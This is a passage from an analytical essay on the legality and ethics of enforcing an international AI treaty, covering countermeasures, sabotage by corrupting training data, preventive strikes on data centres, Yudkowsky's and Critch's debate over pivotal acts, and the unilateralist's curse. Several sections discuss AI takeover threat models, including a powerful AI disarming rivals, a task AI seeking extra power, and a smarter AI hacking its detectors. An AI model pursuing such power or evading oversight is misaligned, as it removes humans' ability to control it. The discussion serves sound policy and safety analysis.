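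The injured state can also take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break an obligation to the violator, such as freezing its assets, but are lawful because they respond to the violator's breach. The official commentary in *Countermeasures* explains the conditions set by the UN's rules on state responsibility. The injured state must first demand that the violator comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate, reversible where possible, and aimed only at the responsible state. They must not involve force. If the accusation is wrong, the state that took the countermeasures may itself have broken the law.

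States may use countermeasures to press a violator to stop and repair the damage, but not to punish it. Iklé thought that only punishment beyond restoring the balance would deter cheating. Members of an AI treaty who agreed with him would have to write penalties into the text or use retorsion, which means measures that break no obligation. Refusing to sell chips usually counts as retorsion, so members could also do it to a state that never joined the treaty. They could not take countermeasures against that state for exceeding limits it had never accepted, because it would have done nothing unlawful.

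### Sabotage below the level of force

Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI programme, for example by corrupting the data its models learn from. They think most operations of this kind would fall below the threshold of force, so the saboteur would not have to claim self-defence. That threshold is uncertain. Many lawyers argue that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen found that no state had made that claim. A cyberattack that set a data centre on fire would be harder to distinguish from a bombing.

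Sabotage below the threshold can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that state is free to decide. Corn and Jensen's test for coercion is what the saboteur intends. Quietly slowing a rival's research may not be coercion, but corrupting its data to dictate its policy might be. This is a problem for treaty enforcers, because they want the other government to change its policy.

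However, a treaty would also strengthen the legal case for sabotage. Corn and Jensen note that ordinary AI research usually breaks no international rule, so it gives other states no grounds for countermeasures. A training run that broke the treaty would provide those grounds, and a government that had signed a limit on training could no longer call its training runs a purely domestic matter. Members could defend mild sabotage as a countermeasure if they had first demanded that the violator stop. Turning off the violator's chips would be easier to defend than destroying them, because it is reversible.

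| Measure | Against a member that broke the limits | Against a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful unless another treaty requires the sale | Lawful unless another treaty requires the sale |
| Freezing state assets | Possible as a countermeasure | No breach to respond to |
| Corrupting training data | Possible as a countermeasure if it stays below force | May be unlawful intervention |
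| Bombing a data centre | Needs Security Council authorisation, self-defence or valid consent | Needs Security Council authorisation or self-defence |

### Is a forbidden training run an armed attack?

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the attack must have begun. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional test for imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need to act must be so urgent that it leaves no alternative and no time to deliberate.

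Lawyers often call action against an imminent attack pre-emptive, and action against a danger that might arise later preventive. Hitting bombers as they prepare to take off on a raid would be pre-emptive. Destroying the factory that makes them, in case their owner someday attacks, would be preventive, and few lawyers think Article 51 permits it.

Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It*, which MIRI's November text closely matches, invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary. But much of the force it permits is preventive, because it requires only the forbidden work, and not an attack, to be under way or imminent. A member could therefore bomb a data centre before training had started, even though an attack using the finished system might be years away or might never come.

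Loss of control fits Article 51 even less well. A government that builds superintelligence to cure diseases is not attacking anyone, even if it is reckless. If the system later attacked other countries, they might have a right to defend themselves even though nobody ordered the attack, but by then they might be unable to.

Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. They were writing about competition over AI in general, so their conclusion does not settle the case of a superintelligence close to completion. A country would have a much stronger claim of self-defence if another government had such a system and a known plan to use it to disable that country's defences. A first training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would fall far short of an imminent armed attack.

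### Can a state agree in advance to be attacked?

Consent is a more promising basis for action against members, because they would have signed a treaty that authorises it. The International Law Commission (2007) confirms that a state can consent in advance to conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. The consent must be clear and freely given, and it covers only conduct within its limits. If a government lets foreign troops stay for a fixed period, they may not stay longer. Under Article XII, members would have accepted only necessary and proportionate action based on credible evidence. A strike that relied on weak evidence, or that went beyond stopping the project, would fall outside their consent.

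The law is less clear about a government that changes its mind. A state that has invited foreign troops in can normally tell them to leave, and a member of an AI treaty might likewise withdraw its consent to the use of force when an attack is imminent. The attackers would answer that under the Vienna Convention a party can leave a treaty only as its terms allow or with everyone's agreement. That argument would be convincing in a trade dispute, but many lawyers doubt that a state can bind itself so firmly to accept an attack.

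The coalition's case would be weaker still against a former member. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has withdrawn from a treaty no longer has to perform it "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The MIRI draft does provide otherwise, because it allows protective action against former members. But the coalition would then be relying on consent that the state had openly withdrawn to justify attacking it.

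Cyprus accepted something similar in 1960, in a treaty with Britain, Greece and Turkey. If those three countries could not agree on joint action, each could act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had set up. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still there. Unlike the Cyprus treaty, Article XII explicitly forbids permanent occupation, but it also lets each member decide alone when to act.

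Coercion can also invalidate consent. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. If a country joined because of an ultimatum like the one MIRI expects, its agreement to Article XII might be invalid.

Article 53 of the Convention could void the whole treaty, including the training limits and inspections, if a court found that Article XII permitted aggression. Article 53 voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states can't agree to set it aside, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. Article 44 does not let the parties save the rest of such a treaty by deleting the offending clause. A court might avoid this result by reading Article XII as allowing only what the Charter allows. The drafters could also write that limit into the text. They would give up little,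 because under Article 103 of the Charter its obligations already prevail over those in any other treaty.

Article XII is weakest where it authorises action against states that never signed the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-member without its consent. The members can promise one another not to call a strike aggression, but the target and every other non-member could still do so. If nearly all states came to treat the limits on AI as binding, those limits might eventually become customary law and apply to non-members too, but even then a breach would not by itself justify force.

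### How governments judged Osirak and Iran

Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, UN Security Council *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All 15 members voted for it, including the United States, according to the Council's voting record. The resolution entitled Iraq to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel. It also described the raid as a serious threat to the IAEA's entire inspection system. The same concern would apply to an AI treaty whose members bombed sites under inspection.

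The council noted that Iraq had a good record with the inspectors and that Israel had not joined the NPT. It might have been more lenient toward Israel if inspectors had reported an Iraqi violation, but a violation would still not have been an armed attack.

Governments were more divided over Iran. The strikes of June 2025 began a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared their aim. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, denied that they broke international law.

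Khachatryan considers the February 2026 attacks on Iran plainly illegal because the Security Council had not authorised them, Iran was not attacking the United States or Israel when they began, and negotiations were continuing. He also argues that the declared aim of changing Iran's government was a separate violation. An operation with that aim would also break Article XII.

He writes that the illegality is "not in dispute", but by his own account several governments avoided saying so. France, Germany and Britain issued a joint statement that called on Iran to negotiate but did not call the strikes unlawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. These reactions might mean that the rule against preventive force is weakening, or only that allies did not want a quarrel with Washington. Governments that stay silent for that second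 reason have not agreed to a new rule.

### Should the law make room for extreme threats?

Supporters of looser rules argue that the old idea of imminence depends on a visible threat and time to respond. The Bush administration made this argument in its 2002 national security strategy, which called for adapting the concept to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed judging imminence by several factors, including how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender will have another good chance to stop it. If a superintelligence could not be stopped once it was running, the last chance to act might come during training.

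This argument is reasonable, but it would justify fewer strikes than Article XII allows. The possible harm from a forbidden run is enormous, but the probability of that harm is unknown, and probably low for the first run above the limit. Other governments might also have months to try milder means before the violator reached a dangerous level. Bethlehem's factors would support a strike only near the end of that period, and only with good evidence that the system was dangerous.

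Khachatryan replies that a right to attack because of what a country may later be able to do "has no limiting principle." Any powerful state could use it against any neighbour whose capabilities it feared. The United States and China could each invoke it against the other today over AI. A UN panel similarly concluded in 2004 that a state with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing all states to.

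A treaty with a measurable limit would partly answer this objection. A government would need evidence of training above a fixed number of FLOP or of chips outside monitored sites, and could not attack just because it found a rival's AI programme alarming. But such evidence would show that the rival had broken a rule, not that an attack was coming. The acting state would also still judge its own evidence.

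Governments could also leave the law as it is and accept that someone may one day break it for a good reason. An independent commission took roughly this view of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorised, calling it illegal but legitimate. The prospect of condemnation at the UN would be unlikely to stop a government convinced that a rival's project was about to kill everyone, but it might stop a government using AI as a pretext for an attack, because that government has less at stake.

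## Does enforcement by a coalition differ from a unilateral pivotal act?

A government that bombed a foreign data centre because it expected the project inside to kill everyone would be attempting what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. The term usually means a single action, taken by the first group with powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Supporters of a treaty often present it as the alternative to a pivotal act, but a sceptic can argue that the treaty amounts to one if it depends on force against governments that refuse it.

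### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" on Arbital, a website that hosted his explanations of AI safety concepts. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes his definition: actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later." He wanted the meaning to stay narrow because he expected people to stretch it to include modest work they already preferred to do. The term originally included disasters too. According to *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, someone edited the Arbital page, after checking with Yudkowsky, to cover only good outcomes.

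This definition does not require force. In one of the early examples, an AI copies fifty researchers' brains into computers and runs the copies 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives them far more time for research and takes no property from rivals. By the same definition, a treaty that permanently removed the danger would also be pivotal, so the sceptic would be right but the point would be trivial. People worry about a narrower kind of act, in which one group uses a very powerful AI to stop everyone else by force.

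In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky explained why he thought something like this was necessary. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expected that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. In his view, the first group with a safe and powerful AI would therefore have to use it to stop the rest.

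His example was "burn all GPUs", in which the AI would build tiny machines to find and destroy the world's AI chips. He said he did not advocate this and used it only to show roughly how much power the real act would take. He also argued that there are no weak pivotal acts, because any AI capable enough to stop other developers would also be capable enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky had earlier hoped to keep the AI for this job as limited as possible. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* describes a task-directed AI as one that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. A goal counts as a task if putting in more effort eventually stops improving the result. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky suggested that such a system might be safer because it could work with limited resources and intelligence. But he saw two obstacles. More power helps with almost any task, so the system would have a reason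 to acquire it. An AI with general ability can also often work out the skills its designers tried to leave out.

By 2022 he was more pessimistic. A system that could find and destroy every AI chip would need dangerous abilities no matter how narrow its instructions were. He compared running one to running a nuclear core that melts down unless its design keeps it stable.

### Critch's case for a shared process

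Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He thought a laboratory would do harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They would struggle to work with outsiders, and as the team grew they would start to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rivals would learn of the plan from departing staff, fear an attack and race harder.

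Critch agreed that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them will probably cause a catastrophe, but he also argued that this doesn't mean the first laboratory with a safe AI must stop them by itself. The laboratory could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, which would give those outsiders a reason to support regulation.

He thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses, and his examples of emergencies included "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". But he objected to AI developers planning and carrying out such an attack.

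Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described how many institutions could produce a decisive result together. He imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would disable equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it. He expected the shared version to be safer because the changes would be gradual and cause less alarm.

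Yudkowsky replied that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

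The sceptic's objection is fair, but it applies only to countries that refuse to install emitters and to members that later change their minds. If every government installed emitters on its own territory, under its own laws, no country would have to attack another.

One commenter on Critch's first post made a more practical objection, writing that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" and that people favour unilateral acts because they doubt anyone can persuade bodies such as the UN. Another described a trade-off in which a group with more political ability needs less technical power. A person who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, while a leader with unlimited political power would need no AI. On this view, a treaty replaces most of the technical power with political agreement. One commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*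 would drop the term "pivotal act" because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer.

### Could a narrower AI help governments agree?

If governments provide the political power, AI could do a smaller job than destroying the world's chips: helping with verification. It could, for instance, compare chip records from thousands of sites, search satellite images for hidden data centres, or look for flaws in tamper-evident seals. Customs officers, police and armed forces would enforce the treaty. The AI would not need to overpower anyone, and inspectors could check its findings before a government acted on them.

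Even detection may be hard to keep simple. One commenter discussing Critch's immune system argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to process many kinds of input and receive regular updates, so a much smarter AI could probably hack it. Checking compliance with limits on chips and training runs is easier, because nobody has to judge whether an AI is dangerous.

Better verification would make governments more willing to join, but it would not stop one that openly refused. The coalition could not ignore that government. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years, although nobody knows how much longer it would need to reach superintelligence. MIRI accepts that if only some countries join, reckless ones can race ahead, and members may need increasingly invasive and destabilising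 countermeasures.

### What changes when a coalition uses the force?

Under the MIRI draft, one member of the coalition could attack alone, because Article XII lets any member act first and face the council's review afterwards. Scher and colleagues write that no agreement can prevent a member from doing what it thinks its security requires. According to MIRI, members would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. A member that opposed a strike would therefore have promised not to impede it.

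The attack itself could therefore be unilateral. Six features of the surrounding agreement determine whether it would still differ from a pivotal act.

Coalition enforcement differs from a unilateral pivotal act in that member states have consented to the rules, though lawyers have doubts about consenting in advance to an attack. This difference disappears for states that never joined. Members' consent is also limited, because under Article XIV amendments take effect once the council agrees on them, and the other members can only make recommendations. A small country could therefore join the agreement and later be bound by terms that Washington and Beijing had rewritten. If it then left, it would have to give up its large chip clusters.

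An AI that burned all GPUs would destroy every owner's chips, including those of people who had done nothing dangerous. A coalition that publishes a training limit in advance threatens only those who cross it or prepare to, so a holdout can avoid an attack by staying below the limit. This is probably the most important difference. It answers part of Critch's worry about fear, because a rival has less reason to race if it can avoid an attack by stopping. However, the council could change the rules at any time, and a holdout would have no vote. The threat would be more predictable if the coalition had to give outsiders notice before tightening a limit.

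The training limit would apply to the United States and China as well as to everyone else. The NPT, by contrast, let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from having them. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, so the strongest countries would also be making a sacrifice.

Enforcement would treat members much less equally than the limit would. Besides holding vetoes, the United States and China would be the only members entitled to everything the technical body learned. The body could authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considered safe, as long as neither power objected. If both powers wanted to bend the rules, the other members might never find out.

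Article XII forbids using an operation to seize territory or change a regime. Coalitions have a mixed record of keeping to such limits. In 1991 the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped. President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that the coalition's Arab members would have deserted if it had gone on to Baghdad. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya to protect civilians, and the operation ended with Gaddafi's overthrow.

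Coalition partners can restrain a powerful country by withdrawing help it needs. The United States or China might not need help to attack a small holdout, but the other members could still protest, impose sanctions or leave the coalition. By contrast, if a laboratory had used superintelligence to disarm everyone else, nobody would be strong enough to hold it to its promises.

The United States and China would control the council's verdict on any attack, and a country outside the treaty could not file a complaint, because Article XI gives that right only to members. Even an honest review would come too late to prevent a mistaken attack. The public statement that Article XII requires would at least let other governments judge whether the attacker had told the truth. That is a weak safeguard, but a laboratory carrying out a pivotal act would face no review.

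**A coalition would not need a dominant AI.** It would use armed forces, export controls and intelligence services that already exist, so it would not have to trust an untested AI with the power to disarm the world. Critch considered that trust one of the main dangers of a pivotal act. This difference does not depend on consent or on who controls the council.

The MIRI draft also bears on Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin*, because it is meant to stop progress in both hardware and software everywhere. If it worked, humans could do most of what he had expected would require a powerful AI. But conventional forces can enforce such a halt only against countries much weaker than the coalition.

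### MIRI's wartime analogy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between rivals who face a common enemy. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI argues that the United States and China could overcome their distrust in the same way if they saw superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as Nazi Germany.

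MIRI contrasts these coalitions with NATO, which exists to deter an attack. MIRI expects that some governments and companies will want superintelligence too badly for any threat to deter them, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible. MIRI considers it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other will have enough doubt to hesitate. In that scenario, other countries and large companies range from supportive to hostile.

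The comparison with the Allies in the Second World War helps explain why rivals might cooperate and accept high costs. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost far less. But the Allies were fighting countries that had attacked them, whereas a country that merely refuses to join an AI treaty has attacked nobody, and its government may sincerely believe that its research is safe. MIRI acknowledges that people could object that the AI threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat, and answers that the threat will become clearer with time.

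Iran, which was neutral in 1941, is closer to the position of a holdout. Britain and the Soviet Union, newly allied against Germany, invaded it that August to secure a supply route and remove German influence, and the shah abdicated within weeks. In January 1942 the two allies promised to leave within six months of the end of the war. British troops left on time in 1946, but Soviet troops stayed past the deadline and withdrew only after American pressure and an Iranian complaint to the Security Council. Most people now consider the cause behind the invasion just, but it still brought down a ruler and left a foreign army in place longer than promised.

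MIRI also writes that coalitions last only as long as the threat, but the Greek case is less reassuring. After the Persian army left Greece, Athens led a new league to continue the war. It forced the city of Carystus to join and besieged Naxos when that city tried to leave, and the league gradually became an Athenian empire. An AI coalition might have to last for decades, with nobody able to say exactly when the danger had passed. Its leaders would have plenty of time to develop other reasons for keeping it.

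MIRI also argues, without relying on wartime history, that attacks under a treaty should be compared with attacks under no rules rather than with peace. Governments that come to fear superintelligence may attack AI projects whether or not a treaty exists. An agreement could make attacks less common by giving these governments inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly exit, and it would set limits on any attacks that still took place.

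This is a good argument if frightened governments would strike anyway. If most would hesitate, Article XII might lead to more attacks, because members promise not to retaliate and have to stand aside when others act against a holdout. No direct evidence shows which effect would be larger.

### How many governments should have to agree?

Letting each government decide alone would be risky even if they all meant well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take a step that affects the whole group. If each follows its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because one actor overestimating the benefits is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem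 at auctions, where the winner may be the person who overestimated the item's value.

The unilateralist's curse clearly applies to AI laboratories considering a pivotal act. The first laboratory to act would probably be one of the most confident that its own AI was safe, and that confidence might be mistaken.

It applies to governments too. Suppose ten of them independently examine evidence about a foreign AI project. If no attack is needed, each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring one. If an attack is needed, each has a 70% chance of recognising this. The table shows how often an attack would happen under different decision rules.

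| Who must favour an attack | Chance of attack when none is needed | Chance of attack when one is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Two particular governments | 1% | 49% |
| At least six of the ten | 0.015% | 85% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 3% |

Article XII works like the first row if ten members have the means to attack. The US–China council works like the second row, since both powers have to agree before it can recommend protective action. In this example, requiring six of ten votes would lead to fewer unnecessary attacks than the council and fewer failures to attack when necessary. It would prevent almost all of the unnecessary attacks that Article XII allows, but also 15% of the necessary ones.

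Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each mistake is. When one alarm in ten is genuine, letting anyone act is better only if missing a necessary attack is at least 39 times as bad as making an unnecessary one. Someone who expects a missed project to cause human extinction may well accept that ratio, but someone who thinks an unnecessary attack could start a nuclear war probably won't.

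The figures hold only if governments make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they share intelligence. Suppose all ten governments believe the same false report 5% of the time, and their other mistakes are independent, with each government's total error rate still at 10%. The chance that at least six wrongly favour an attack rises from 0.015% to 5%. Adding more governments that trust the same report would not bring it below 5%. The MIRI draft partly guards against this by having the United States and China run separate verification efforts, although both would also receive the same information from the technical body.

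Shared interests can have the same effect as shared evidence. The United States and China would both benefit if a third country's AI industry fell behind, so they might both accept weak evidence against that country. Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out such motives because it assumes that actors care only about the common good.

Who gets to vote also matters. A coalition protects better against the unilateralist's curse when its membership is fixed and doubters can vote no. If it includes only governments that already favour an attack, it offers little protection, because those that disagree stay out. In 2003 the United States and Britain could not find nine votes in the Security Council for a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, so they withdrew the resolution and invaded with a few allies. Iraq no longer had the weapons they cited as grounds for the invasion.

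Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage actors from going ahead alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse doesn't affect every kind of actor, since one that knows it may be wrong can correct for this. In the example, suppose a government initially sees a 50% chance that an attack is needed. If its own analysts then favour one, its estimate should rise to 88%. If it also learns that two other governments independently reached the opposite conclusion, the estimate should fall to 44%. Requiring governments to share their assessments before acting could thus prevent some mistakes without giving anyone a veto.

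Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Someone who acts without permission is sometimes right when everyone else is wrong. In an AI crisis, that could be the one government whose spies had found the hidden data centre. But an attack that can't be undone calls for more caution than publishing an unpopular scientific result.

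### Is a coalition more like the police?

Police use force against people who never personally agreed to the law, yet hardly anyone calls an arrest a unilateral act. An arrest is acceptable because citizens in a democracy can vote out the legislators who write the laws, and because those laws bind the police too. A judge independent of the police also usually has to approve a search, and a court later decides whether the suspect is guilty.

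An attack under Article XII would follow a published rule, but no independent body would approve it in advance or judge it later. The drafters could bring it closer to policing by requiring something like a search warrant. For example, a panel of countries with no leading AI project could assess the evidence within a day or two, while many forbidden runs would still be far from a dangerous level. The United States and China might reject this requirement for the same reason they would want a veto on the council.

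Another comparison is collective security, in which states agree to act together against an aggressor. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council voted 12 to 2 to authorise force and gave Iraq 47 days to leave. Iraq opposed the decision, but as a UN member it had accepted the council's authority. Everyone could also see that Iraq had invaded. Governments would find it much harder to agree about a training run that had hurt no one and might never hurt anyone.

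In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom makes a general case for creating stronger authorities before a disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that surviving some black balls would require far more effective policing of individuals and far stronger global governance of states. If superintelligence is such a technology, voluntary agreement may not be enough. But Bostrom recognises that an authority strong enough to protect the world could also become oppressive, and his argument doesn't establish that any particular pair of countries may appoint themselves as that authority.

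A world authority could also be a monopoly. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) suggest that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits on every country, though states might lose some sovereignty. They note that many scholars and policymakers preferred this option early in the nuclear age. They also found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The MIRI plan would require the United States and China to restrict their own development of such a technology while forcing other countries to do the same.

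### Would it be right, and would it work?

The moral case for coercing a holdout rests on the risk it imposes on others, not on its consent. A government that builds a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone exposes over eight billion people to that risk, which amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Most of those people live in other countries and had no say, so the government can hardly object that other states acted without its consent.

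This argument depends on the danger, so it would justify enforcement by one country as much as by a hundred. The number of countries matters morally because people disagree about how large the danger is. A government that puts the risk at one in a million may be wrong without being reckless or dishonest. When people can't agree on the facts, a fair way of deciding gives the losing side some reason to accept the result. A council of the two leading AI powers, in which the accused holdout has no voice, gives the holdout very little reason to accept its decisions. The council would have a better claim to acceptance if it heard the holdout's case, let states with less at stake judge the evidence, and compensated the holdout for what it gave up.

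If humanity is as certain to die without intervention as some people believe, they are right to put survival ahead of fair procedures. But every group planning a pivotal act would claim the same certainty, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust whoever is most convinced.

A coalition can be effective without being fair. If the United States and China controlled it, its moral claim would be weaker, but a small holdout would have almost no hope of resisting. The coalition could then often succeed without bombing anyone, even if its terms were unjust. A more representative council might have a stronger right to act but take longer to do so.

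The differences between a coalition and a lone attacker matter least when the violator is the United States or China. With the council deadlocked, any attack would probably be unilateral, launched by the other power on its own evidence. It would still fall short of the pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, because it would probably only delay one project and would not give the attacker an AI that could disarm everyone else.
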